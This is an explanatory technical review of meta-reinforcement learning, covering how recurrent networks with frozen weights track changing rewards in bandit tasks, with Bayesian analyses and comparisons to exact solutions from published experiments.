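# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that track changing rewards in their recurrent activity

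## How a network with fixed weights can go on learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. When the agent is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Ordinarily the agent learns only through these adjustments, so once the weights are frozen, it keeps responding to each situation as it did when training stopped.

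Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one network on a long series of related tasks with different rewards, until the network can pick up a new task of the same kind within a few attempts. The network is usually recurrent, which means it carries information about past events from one time step to the next in a pattern of activity called the hidden state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes slow reinforcement learning in the weights giving rise to a separate, faster learning procedure in the activity. Even if every weight is then frozen, the agent will still shift its choices toward whatever is being rewarded.

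### Bandit tasks and changing payoffs

Most of the basic experiments use a bandit task, named after the slot machine. On each trial, the agent picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm has its own reward probability or amount, which the agent can learn only by trying it. The simplest version has two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0.

Researchers usually score an agent by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm on every trial. If μ*(t) is the expected payoff of the best arm on trial t, and μ(aₜ, t) that of the arm the agent chose, then regret over T trials is

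R(T) = Σ [μ*(t) − μ(aₜ, t)], summed from t = 1 to T.

If two arms give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.8 to the regret, whether or not that pull was rewarded. An agent choosing at random for 100 trials would have an expected regret of 40.

In a restless bandit, the payoffs change during play regardless of what the player does. They may drift gradually or jump, and a trial on which they jump is called a change point. Volatility is how fast or how often the payoff probabilities change. *Flexible learning in complex worlds* treats a reversal, an unannounced swap of the better and worse arms, as a particular form of volatility. When changes are abrupt, volatility can be measured by the hazard rate, the probability that a change occurs on any given trial. Change points are 100 trials apart on average at a hazard rate of 0.01, and 10 trials apart at a rate of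 0.1.

### The delta rule

A very simple learner helps to show what changing payoffs demand. The delta rule keeps one number V for each arm, an estimate of its payoff, and corrects it after each outcome r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and the one the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that is added to the estimate. Over many trials, the estimate becomes a weighted average of past outcomes, in which an outcome k trials back has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* notes that these weights decay exponentially when the learning rate is constant.

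Suppose an arm has been giving a reward with probability 0.9 for a long time, so the learner's estimate V is near 0.9, and the probability suddenly falls to 0.1. If the learner keeps sampling the arm, its estimate after n trials is, on average, 0.1 + 0.8(1 − α)ⁿ.

| Trials since the fall | Expected V at α = 0.1 | Expected V at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
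| 4 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The slow learner needs seven trials to get below 0.5, and the fast learner needs two. But speed is not the only thing that matters, so a high learning rate is not always better.

A high learning rate makes estimates less accurate when the reward probabilities are stable, because individual outcomes are noisy (an arm that gives a reward nine times in ten still fails once in ten) and each one moves the estimate further. For an arm with a constant reward probability, the variance v of the estimate V settles where one more update leaves it unchanged. If σ² is the variance of a single reward, this means v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = σ² · α/(2 − α). At α = 0.1 the variance of the estimate is about 0.05 of the reward variance, the same as for a plain average of the last 19 outcomes. At α = 0.5 it is about 0.33,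 the same as for an average of three. If two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation of each estimate is about 0.11 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5 it is about 0.28, which is larger than the 0.2 gap between the arms, so the faster learner will often rank them in the wrong order.

*Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning*, which uses a model of synapses estimating a reward probability, calls this conflict the adaptability-precision tradeoff. The best balance depends on volatility. A learner that takes seven trials to catch up loses little if changes come every 100 trials, but a great deal if they come every ten. Simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* support this for a learner with separate rates for outcomes better and worse than expected. Higher rates helped more in a volatile environment than in a stable one. The effect was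 larger for the rate applied to worse-than-expected outcomes, probably because a change in payoffs tends to produce a run of them.

The delta rule learns by updating a stored number, V, while its formula and α stay fixed. A recurrent network with frozen weights can learn in much the same way, with its weights corresponding to the formula and its hidden state to V. The comparison is loose, since no one writes the network's formula by hand and its hidden state holds dozens of numbers where the delta rule holds one per arm. The network could in principle use some of those extra numbers to track how changeable the payoffs have been, and adjust how quickly it corrects its estimates.

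### The recurrent agent

The reference design comes from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), a DeepMind paper. Its core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. For the two-armed bandits, 48 hidden units were enough. Each trial runs as follows.

1. The network receives the action it took on the previous trial, the reward that followed, and the trial number.
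2. It combines these inputs with the hidden state left from the previous trial and computes a new hidden state.
3. From the new hidden state it computes two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each arm, and the value is a prediction of the reward still to come.
4. The program draws an arm according to the policy. The bandit pays or does not pay, and the result becomes an input on the next trial.

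No part of this design is set aside for estimates of the arms' payoffs. If such estimates exist, training has put them there.

In the basic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new payoff probability for each arm, uniformly between 0 and 1, and holds both constant until the episode ends. It also resets the hidden state, so no activity carries over from the previous episode.

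The advantage actor-critic algorithm changes the weights. It compares the reward that followed a choice with the reward that the value output predicted. It then adjusts the weights to make that choice more probable given that hidden state if the reward was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. It also adjusts the value output toward the reward that followed. A bonus for varied choices, which fades to zero over training, keeps the policy from settling too soon. The algorithm traces the effects of each weight back through the full 100 trials, so a weight that helped to store a useful outcome on trial 3 can get credit for a good choice on trial 40. This is how a network that starts with random weights learns to store useful information.

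Two learning processes run at different speeds. The slower one, the outer loop, is actor-critic training, which changes the weights across two million choices in this experiment. The faster one, the inner loop, is the adaptation within a single episode, carried by the hidden state. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define the inner loop as the learned algorithm and the outer loop as the procedure that learns it. Wang and colleagues stress that the inner loop can have its own way of exploring and its own effective learning rate (how far one outcome moves the agent's estimate), both quite different from the settings used to train the weights.

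Wang and colleagues tested the network by setting the outer loop's learning rate to zero and running 300 new episodes with newly drawn bandits. The hidden state was reset at the start of each episode but could change within it, so any improvement between trial 1 and trial 100 must have come from the network's activity. The published curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen training settings. Wang and colleagues picked those five using half of the test episodes and plotted the results from the other half. This reduces selection bias, but the curves still show how good runs perform more than how a typical run does.

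Reward affects this system in two ways. The network receives it as an input on the next trial, and the outer loop uses it to change the weights. Wang and colleagues separated the two by removing only the reward input, so that reward still shaped the weights during training. Performance was at chance on all the bandit tasks, including the easiest, in which one arm pays 0.9 and the other 0.1. It was also at chance on a more elaborate task, in which a first choice leads to one of two further states that differ in payoff.

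They had expected this result, which seems almost unavoidable. The better arm varies at random from episode to episode, so the weights cannot usefully favour either one, and a record of past actions without their outcomes gives no clue to which arm is better. Beck and colleagues note more generally that the reward function is part of what the agent does not know about its task, so it needs to observe samples of reward. The control shows that the agent's success depends on the rewards it receives within the episode rather than on some unnoticed regularity in the set-up, but it does not show what the network computes from those rewards.

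### Where the method came from

The idea that a recurrent network might adapt without changing its weights predates modern deep learning. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) credits Cotter and Conwell in 1990, and later Younger and colleagues in 1999, with showing that fixed-weight recurrent networks can do this. The practical method dates from *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), in which Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used supervised learning, where a network trains on correct answers rather than rewards.

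Hochreiter and colleagues' network had to predict the output of an unknown mathematical function. At each step it received a new argument x and the correct answer for the previous step. Given the current answer, it could simply have copied that. The function changed from one sequence of examples to the next, so the network could do well only by working out the current function from the answers so far. The researchers tried three kinds of recurrent network on simple logical functions of two inputs, and only the LSTM succeeded. Its error peaked sharply whenever a new function began, then fell within a few examples. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights learned to approximate any function from a family of quadratic functions of two variables after about 35 examples.

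To extend this to reinforcement learning, researchers gave the network the previous action and its reward instead of the previous correct answer. Wang and colleagues did this independently of Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and both groups reported it in November 2016. Duan and colleagues described their method in *RL2* (2016). It is usually written RL², short for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Among their inspirations, they name *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* by Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, an earlier companion to the 2001 work.

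RL² works on the same principle and gives broadly similar results, but differs in its details. Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM, and trained it with trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average reward of 78.7, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical method derived mathematically for bandits whose payoffs do not change over time. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

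To find the cause of that shortfall, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same type of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched the method's performance. A network of this size with fixed weights could therefore carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it. When a meta-RL agent adapts badly, the fault may lie in its training rather than in what its hidden activity can do.

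### Changes between episodes and changes within them

Both 2016 papers reset the hidden state when a new task begins, but they divide time differently. Duan and colleagues let the agent attempt the same task over several episodes, keep the hidden state from one episode to the next, and clear it only when the task changes. They call this series of episodes a trial. One of their tests placed the agent in a small maze with a hidden target and gave it two attempts. Successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, with no change to the weights. The agent's memory was imperfect, and it sometimes found the target on the first attempt but searched for it from scratch on the second.

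The reset makes a change of task easy to handle. When the program draws new payoffs at the start of an episode, it also erases everything the network had stored about the old ones, so the agent has nothing to unlearn. Hochreiter and colleagues also reset their networks after each sequence, so the fall in error after each peak in their experiment is learning from a blank start, although they present the result as prediction in a rapidly changing series.

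An agent receives no explicit signal when the rewards change in the middle of an episode. Suppose it has spent 40 trials choosing an arm that gives a reward nine times in ten, and the two arms then swap reward probabilities. The first sign is likely to be a missing reward, but that arm already failed to give a reward about once in ten trials. Two misses in a row are better evidence, since they have a probability of 0.01 before the swap and 0.81 after it. By then, the agent has made two poor choices, and its hidden state still carries the effects of the 40 earlier trials. It has to override those effects using only its own actions and rewards.

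Training on bandits with constant payoffs gives a network no practice at discarding old evidence. When payoffs are constant, old outcomes are as informative as new ones, so a sensible learner adjusts its estimate less with each outcome. An ordinary running average, for example, moves by a tenth of the prediction error on the tenth outcome and by a fiftieth on the fiftieth. For the outer loop to produce an agent that discards old evidence, doing so should earn more reward in at least some training episodes. Wang and colleagues included one such experiment, using a restless bandit whose payoffs changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others.

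## Why theory predicts tracking, and how close networks come to the exact solution

The outer loop moves a network's weights toward whatever works best on average over the training tasks. For a network that predicts what comes next, a short calculation shows that this is Bayesian inference about the current task, with the training distribution as the prior. If payoffs change during the training tasks, the inference has to cover those changes too, so an ideal network would infer from its observations when a change has probably happened.

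### Training on a mixture of tasks

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument at length, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact version. In each training episode, the program draws a task τ with probability ψ(τ) and uses it to generate a sequence of observations, x. The network sees the observations one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next one before it arrives. Its log loss on the sequence is −log ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observations that occurred.

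The program never tells the network which task it drew. Over many episodes, the network therefore meets each sequence with probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x), summed over all tasks τ,

where τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x. This weighted average is called a Bayesian mixture. Compared with a predictor that uses ξ itself, the network's expected excess loss is

E[−log ρ(x) + log ξ(x)] = KL(ξ‖ρ).

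KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if ρ and ξ are identical, so the mixture is the single best predictor for these training tasks. Any reduction in expected loss brings the network closer to it.

A fixed average may not sound like something that adapts, but its predictions do. By the ordinary rules of probability, the mixture's prediction for the next observation is

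ξ(xₜ | past) = Σ P(τ | past) τ(xₜ | past), summed over all tasks τ.

The weights P(τ | past) are the original ψ(τ) after Bayes' rule has updated them on everything seen so far.

Suppose the program uses two biased coins equally often, one landing heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The first coin starts with two heads in 64% of its sequences and the second in 4%, so 16 out of 17 sequences that start with two heads come from the first coin. Among all the sequences that start this way, the third toss is heads in 13 out of 17. A network that learned this frequency would give the Bayesian answer without calculating which coin produced the tosses. Ortega and colleagues call such training data Bayes-filtered, since the sampling procedure has already applied Bayes' rule to it. They describe the result as amortized inference, meaning that the computation is done in advance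 during training and the finished network approximates the Bayesian update without working it out from scratch.

In the same example, after two heads, always predicting 0.5 gives an average loss 0.21 bits higher than predicting 13/17, while jumping straight to 0.8 adds only 0.005 bits. Training therefore corrects large errors much more strongly than small ones, which is one reason to expect a trained network to come close to the mixture without quite reaching it.

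### What the network has to remember

The mixture's weights depend on past observations, so the network needs a memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model whose prediction depends only on the time step cannot implement the mixture. In the coin example, such a model could do no better than predict 0.5 on every toss, however many parameters it had, because heads and tails are equally common across the two coins. The argument extends to models that see only a fixed number of recent observations, although a longer window should allow a better approximation.

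A learner usually doesn't need to remember the whole past. If the program draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, the best prediction of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so two counts are enough. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Heads then tails gives the same counts as tails then heads, so an efficient learner could be in the same state after either. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 units on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its activity in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice very similar to the one the two counts would produce. But the training objective doesn't force the network to find the smallest adequate summary, and different training runs can produce different summaries.

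If the coin can change during a sequence, the counts are no longer enough. Ten heads followed by five tails suggests a different current coin from five tails followed by ten heads. The summary has to give more weight to recent outcomes, by an amount that depends on how often the training coins changed.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that this kind of learning does not require a designer to divide experience into tasks. An agent with finitely many memory states that learns from a single endless stream of data must return to at least one of those states again and again. Each stretch between returns then works like a training episode, and the environment's state at the start of the stretch serves as the task. The drawback is that a designer cannot easily control what the agent learns to learn.

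Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for a trained network to match the mixture. Some setting of its weights must produce the mixture's predictions (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence).

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) proves that a transformer, a network that looks back over a stored record of its inputs, can handle a change point at an unknown time by approximating the Bayesian average over all the candidate times. The network's width grows with the number of candidates. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits lasting ten trials and limited their capacity by penalizing the amount of information in the weights. The most heavily penalized networks chose mainly by the difference in estimated payoff. As the penalty fell, performance improved and the networks explored more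 like an unpenalized one. A network that cannot hold the best strategy may therefore learn a simpler rule rather than a noisy copy of the best one.

Convergence is harder to guarantee, as Duan and colleagues found with their 50-arm bandits. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) claims to prove that training drives one class of recurrent model toward the best Bayesian predictor as data accumulates. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) treats every trained model as only an approximation, because the ideal conditions don't hold in practice, and proposes a way to estimate the prior a given model has acquired.

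### From prediction to action

An agent that chooses actions is trained to maximize reward, so the KL identity no longer applies directly, but Ortega and colleagues make a related argument. The average reward over sampled training tasks estimates the expected reward over the whole training distribution. The policy that maximizes this expectation is Bayes-optimal. After any history, it picks the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the tasks that could have produced that history. That expected reward includes the value of information, so the agent will sometimes try an uncertain arm because the result could improve its later choices.

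Training such an agent is harder than training a predictor because the agent's actions, unlike a predictor's outputs, affect the data it is trained on, and at first it acts badly. The outer loop has to improve the policy while fitting the network to the data that policy produces. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the network estimates the value of each action and chooses almost at random at first, then steadily more deterministically as its estimates improve. They note that policy-gradient methods, which include actor-critic training, can also be used.

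They also describe how to train agents by imitation when an expert policy is available for every training task. The network learns to predict what the expert would do, while its own choices determine what it sees. The result is Thompson sampling, which in a bandit means choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best one. This explores well, but it is not Bayes-optimal because it does not plan which information to gather.

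A meta-RL agent trains on data generated by its own choices, which keeps it from mistaking its actions for evidence about the task. Its policy has no access to the hidden task, so its past actions carry no information about the task beyond the rewards that followed them. A network trained on records of an expert who always knew the better arm could make this mistake. In those records, a choice of arm A is strong evidence that A is better. If the network then acted by sampling from its own predictions, a random first choice of A would make further choices of A more likely before any reward had favored A. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion.

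### How many losses it takes to change arms

A small reversal task shows what the ideal agent does when payoffs change. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and after each trial they swap with probability h, the hazard rate. Let b be the probability that arm A is currently the better one. If the agent chooses A, Bayes' rule first updates b on the outcome:

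- after a reward, b ← 0.8b / [0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)]
- after no reward, b ← 0.2b / [0.2b + 0.8(1 − b)]

The second step allows for a possible swap before the next trial:

b ← (1 − h)b + h(1 − b)

The first term covers the case where A was better and the arms did not swap, and the second covers the case where A was worse and they did.

The agent doesn't need to explore in this task. A reward from A gives the same information as no reward from B, so the agent learns the same amount whichever arm it chooses. The best policy is therefore to choose A when b is above one half and B when it is below.

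The hazard step also keeps b from exceeding about 0.934 when h = 0.05, or about 0.9987 when h = 0.001, however many rewards A gives in a row. The table starts b at these limits and shows its value after a run of losses on A.

| Losses in a row | b at h = 0.05 | b at h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.934 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.904 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.701 |
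| 5 | 0.075 | 0.370 |

At the higher hazard rate, where swaps come every 20 trials on average, the agent should change arms after two losses in a row. At the lower rate, where they come every 1,000 trials, it should wait for five. Even without a swap, the better arm produces two losses in a row with probability 0.04 and five in a row with probability 0.0003. Two losses are therefore more likely to mean a swap than bad luck when swaps are frequent, but when swaps are rare, bad luck is the better explanation until the fifth loss.

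If the payoffs never swap, b can get arbitrarily close to 1. An agent that starts at one half and sees 40 rewards in a row from A would then need 41 losses to prefer B. This is ideal for a network trained only on constant payoffs, but after a reversal it would keep the agent choosing the worse option for many trials.

The two agents receive the same kinds of input and see the same outcomes, and differ only in h, which neither observes. A network trained on this task learns its value of h from how often the arms swapped during training, so how readily it changes arms is a learned prior. The effective learning rate also varies. At h = 0.001, the first loss lowers b by 0.005 and the fourth lowers it by 0.2. A delta rule with a fixed α cannot reproduce this pattern.

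If some training episodes have h = 0.05 and others h = 0.001, the ideal agent has to infer the hazard rate together with the better arm. It therefore needs a probability for each of the four combinations of arm and hazard rate. Several reversals close together would raise the probability of the higher rate, so the agent would discard old evidence faster and change arms sooner after the next reversal.

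### Trained agents and exact solutions when payoffs are constant

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best strategy. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and its probabilities or averages stayed constant. They trained ten LSTM networks on each task and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. For the bandits, they calculated the exact solution using Gittins indices.

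The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the exact solutions. Mikulik and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two at each step for prediction tasks, but compared only the rewards earned for bandits, since several policies can be equally good. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The researchers also replaced the LSTM with networks that had no recurrent memory and saw only a window of recent steps. These networks performed much worse with short windows. Longer windows restored almost all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off.

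They then tested whether the networks reached these results by a similar computation. They trained one network to translate the LSTM's state into the exact solution's summary, such as its counts of successes and failures, and another to translate in the opposite direction. If the two systems compute in the same way, putting one system's translated state into the other should give the same output as the original system. This worked well from the LSTM to the exact solution but less well in reverse, probably because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give identical counts but may leave the LSTM in different states, so its state can't be recovered from the counts alone.

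In one control, an untrained network's state often translated into the exact summary about as accurately as a trained network's. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every possible history, so a separately trained translator can often recover the summary from that state. Reading an estimate out of hidden activity is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The networks' outputs were more informative because they matched the exact solution's outputs only after training.

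Kuo (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, also found that meta-RL agents can choose almost optimally yet often fail to form a compact version of the Bayesian belief. Training rewards good choices, which a network can make without representing the belief compactly. Adding a module trained to predict observations brought the agents' internal states closer to that belief, even when their policies were already optimal.

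Mikulik and colleagues reset the networks' memory at the start of each episode, as in most of the experiments described earlier. Their results support the Bayesian account for agents that gather evidence about a constant task, but they don't show whether a network can learn to detect an unsignaled change.

### Trained networks and exact solutions with hidden switches

Genewein and colleagues tested this for prediction. They gave networks sequences of 256 zeros and ones, divided into segments within which the probability of a one was constant. At each switch between segments, the researchers drew a new probability from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The networks had to predict each digit from the earlier ones, with no sign of where the switches were.

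The researchers used four rules for placing the switches and compared the networks with several exact methods.

The simplest exact method is the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, which predicts a one with probability (ones + ½)/(n + 1) after n digits. This is the Bayesian prediction for a single segment. The KT Oracle uses the same estimator but resets the counts at every switch. It is given the switch locations, so its score shows what a predictor could achieve if it detected each switch instantly.

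Partition tree weighting (PTW) has no such help. It assumes that a sequence has a switch at its midpoint with probability one half. If there is a switch, each half has a switch at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on. Under this assumption, a sequence of 256 digits has four switches on average. PTW takes a weighted average over all the divisions this rule allows, using a KT estimator within each segment.

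LIN averages over every way to divide the sequence into segments. There are 2²⁵⁵ of these for 256 digits, but an efficient algorithm makes the calculation manageable. LIN's assumed switch probability falls as a segment gets older, from 1/2 after one digit to 1/20 after ten and 1/200 after 100. Unlike the agent with a constant hazard rate, a learner suited to this rule becomes steadily less responsive to new digits the longer a segment lasts.

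Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an added memory stack, and a transformer. They trained each from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 sequences. The score was the total log loss in excess of a predictor that always knew the true probability. (They call this regret, but it measures prediction loss rather than lost reward.)

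| Placing of switches in training and test | Exact method for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of equal length | KT Oracle | Networks learned the timing and matched the Oracle quite reliably |
| PTW's rule | PTW | Best run of each kind was nearly optimal, with the plain recurrent network slightly worse |
| LIN's rule | LIN | All five kinds matched LIN almost exactly from every starting point |
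| Random segment lengths | None known; LIN used as a strong substitute | Networks trained on these sequences outperformed LIN |

Under PTW's rule, the best runs were nearly optimal, but the median runs showed that some kinds of network trained more reliably than others. With random segment lengths, training found a better predictor than the exact methods available, which shows the approach's practical value. With segments of equal length, the networks could learn when each switch was due instead of detecting it, so a network that adapts promptly in such a test may be relying on a schedule.

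The researchers then tested networks trained on PTW's or LIN's rule on random segment lengths. Networks trained on LIN's rule performed very much like LIN. Those trained on PTW's rule did slightly better than PTW, and the more closely a network had matched PTW in the original test, the less robust it was in the new one. PTW is optimal only for its own rule, so a network that copies it accurately makes the same mistakes on other data, while a less accurate copy can do better by chance.

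They also took networks trained on 256-digit sequences and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 digits. All five kinds got worse relative to PTW as the sequences grew longer, with the two LSTM versions declining least. Part of the decline came from a change in the task, because PTW's most likely switch point is the middle of the sequence, which was step 128 in training but comes later in longer sequences. When the LSTM received a 512-digit sequence with no switches, its predictions stayed stable, but most of its shortfall relative to PTW came around steps 128 and 384. It appears to have applied the schedule from training twice, once to each half of the sequence.

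In 512-digit sequences, the most likely switch point is step 256. The recurrent networks underestimated the probability of a switch there, so they predicted better than PTW when no switch occurred and worse when one did. The transformer also seemed to predict poorly in general after step 256, beyond which it had not been trained. In a separate test, networks trained on 32-digit sequences did worse than networks trained at the test length, on both shorter and longer sequences.

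There is strong evidence that networks can learn near-optimal inference about unsignalled changes when predicting a stream of digits. But these networks could not influence the digits and received no reward for choosing well. Mikulik and colleagues compared agents choosing between arms to an exact solution, but only for constant payoffs. Neither study compares a reward-seeking agent with the exact solution to a changing bandit.

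### When the best learned strategy is not to learn

Adapting takes time, and a task may end before the agent has benefited from it. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 0. The other, risky arm has an average reward that is constant within an episode but varies between episodes around −1 with standard deviation σₚ. Individual rewards vary around the episode's average with standard deviation σₗ. When σₚ is large, the risky arm is sometimes the better choice, but if σₗ is also large, the agent needs many pulls to find out.

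Suppose the agent tries the risky arm n times in an episode of T trials, then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ is the risky arm's true average and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of it after n pulls. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average, and the agent has T − n trials left in which to recover the cost.

Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best n involves substantial exploration and conditions where it is zero. Not learning is best when the risky arm is almost never better, or when it is often better but the agent cannot find out in time. When episodes are longer, learning is best under a wider range of conditions.

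LSTM agents trained across the same conditions reproduced both kinds of behaviour, learning and not learning, and the boundary between them shifted with episode length as the theory predicts. In agents that learned, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better, while in the others it settled into a single pattern regardless of the payoffs.

Training became unreliable close to the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under conditions where learning was slightly the better strategy. Some networks explored and learned, while the others never tried the risky arm. The two strategies earn almost the same reward there, and each is better than the strategies in between, so training doesn't always converge on the better one. As a result, two networks with the same design and training tasks can differ in whether they adapt at all.

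A second experiment, in small mazes, showed that the learned strategy depends on the time available. A small reward was always in the same place, while larger rewards moved between episodes. Agents trained on short episodes went straight to the small reward, and agents trained on longer ones searched for the larger rewards. When Lange and Sprekeler changed the episode length at test, performance declined as the length moved further from the one used in training.

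In all these tasks, the payoffs were constant within an episode. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that the time between changes would matter in a similar way to the length of an episode, but they did not test this. The reversal task gives their suggestion some support. At h = 0.4, b can never rise above 0.57, so the arm that looks better has an expected payoff of at most 0.54. If a third arm always gave 0.6, the best policy would be to choose it every time. At h = 0.05, tracking is worthwhile, since even the crude rule of staying with an arm after a reward and switching after a loss earns 0.66 per trial. An agent trained on changing rewards should therefore learn to track them only if the changes are slow enough for what it learns to remain useful.

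### Tasks outside the training distribution

The KL argument concerns average performance on the training distribution. When test tasks differ, its implications depend on how they differ.

The exact mixture still predicts well if the test task was rare in training. If the task made up a fraction w of the training tasks, the mixture's total log loss over a sequence of any length is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. For a task that came up once in 1,000 episodes, the difference is at most about 10 bits. A trained network has no such guarantee, because rare tasks contribute little to its average loss and it may have learned them poorly.

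A task that was absent from training has no w, so the bound no longer applies. The mixture still makes predictions, but only as if some training task had produced the data. An exact Bayesian agent whose training arms always swapped at h = 0.001 would need about five losses before switching arms at each reversal that followed a long run of rewards, however many reversals it had already seen. Its prior gives every other hazard rate zero probability, and using the wrong rate reduces its reward. If training had included both 0.001 and 0.05, the agent could shift toward 0.05 in a faster environment, but not beyond it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, and do not become more cautious when a situation is unfamiliar.

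Some histories, such as those longer than any training episode, could not have occurred in training. These histories contribute nothing to the KL divergence, so two networks could both reach the theoretical optimum in training yet respond differently to such a history. Ortega and colleagues note that the response depends on how the network generalizes. They list generalization beyond the training tasks as an open problem and say they know of no adequate formal language for describing how training tasks shape the resulting strategy.

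## What trained agents do when rewards drift or reverse

Meta-RL agents track changing rewards with their weights frozen, at least when the changes at test resemble those in training. They have beaten several standard methods on restless bandits and collected about as much reward as human volunteers. An agent may do this by detecting from its rewards that the payoffs have changed, or it may have learned during training when to expect a change, and a good score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

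### A restless bandit with two speeds of change

Wang and colleagues again used an LSTM with 48 units for their restless bandit. One arm gave a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and p changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network received no label for the type of episode, so it could tell the two types apart only from its own choices and rewards. It had to do this again in each episode because the program reset its hidden state between episodes.

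After training, the network had lower regret than three standard methods: UCB (upper confidence bound), Thompson sampling and a delta rule. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, and the bonus is larger for arms it has tried less often. Thompson sampling allowed for drifting payoffs but assumed the same speed of drift in every episode. The delta rule used a learning rate of α = 0.5, the best fixed rate for this mixture of episodes.

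None of these methods could adapt its learning speed to the episode, which may be why the network did better. But the network could also exploit the link between the arms, since a reward from one is evidence against the other. Wang and colleagues note of an earlier experiment that standard UCB and Thompson sampling do not use such links. Some of the difference in regret could therefore be unrelated to volatility.

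The published description is also inconsistent. Episodes last 100 steps in the text but 150 in the table of settings. In the caption to the example episodes, p jumps at random times, but the Thompson sampling baseline assumed a Gaussian random walk, in which p moves a little on every trial. If p did jump, this baseline modeled the changes incorrectly and was easier to beat.

### What the fitted learning rates show

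To see whether the network adjusted its learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted delta-rule models to its choices. For a given sequence of choices and rewards, each learning rate α produces a different sequence of estimates V. A second parameter, β, sets how strongly the learner favours the arm with the higher estimate. Together, α and β determine the probability of each choice, and fitting finds the values that make the network's actual choices most probable.

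The researchers joined the episodes into blocks of ten, each containing only slow or only fast changes, and fitted a learning rate to each block. The learning rate was higher in the blocks with fast changes.

The fitting method does not by itself create the increase in estimated α in volatile episodes. Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on an actual delta-rule learner with α fixed at 0.5, and the fit recovered the fixed rate, with no sign of the increase. They ran this check because the estimate might shift with volatility even if the learner never changed. In a stable episode, for example, a learner soon settles on one arm, and many learning rates then predict nearly the same choices.

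They also compared models with and without a free learning rate, using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The models with a free rate described the network better. But the other models fixed α at 0.5, so the free-rate models would also have better described a network with a constant rate of 0.3. The relation between the fitted rate and volatility is therefore better evidence that the network adjusts its learning rate.

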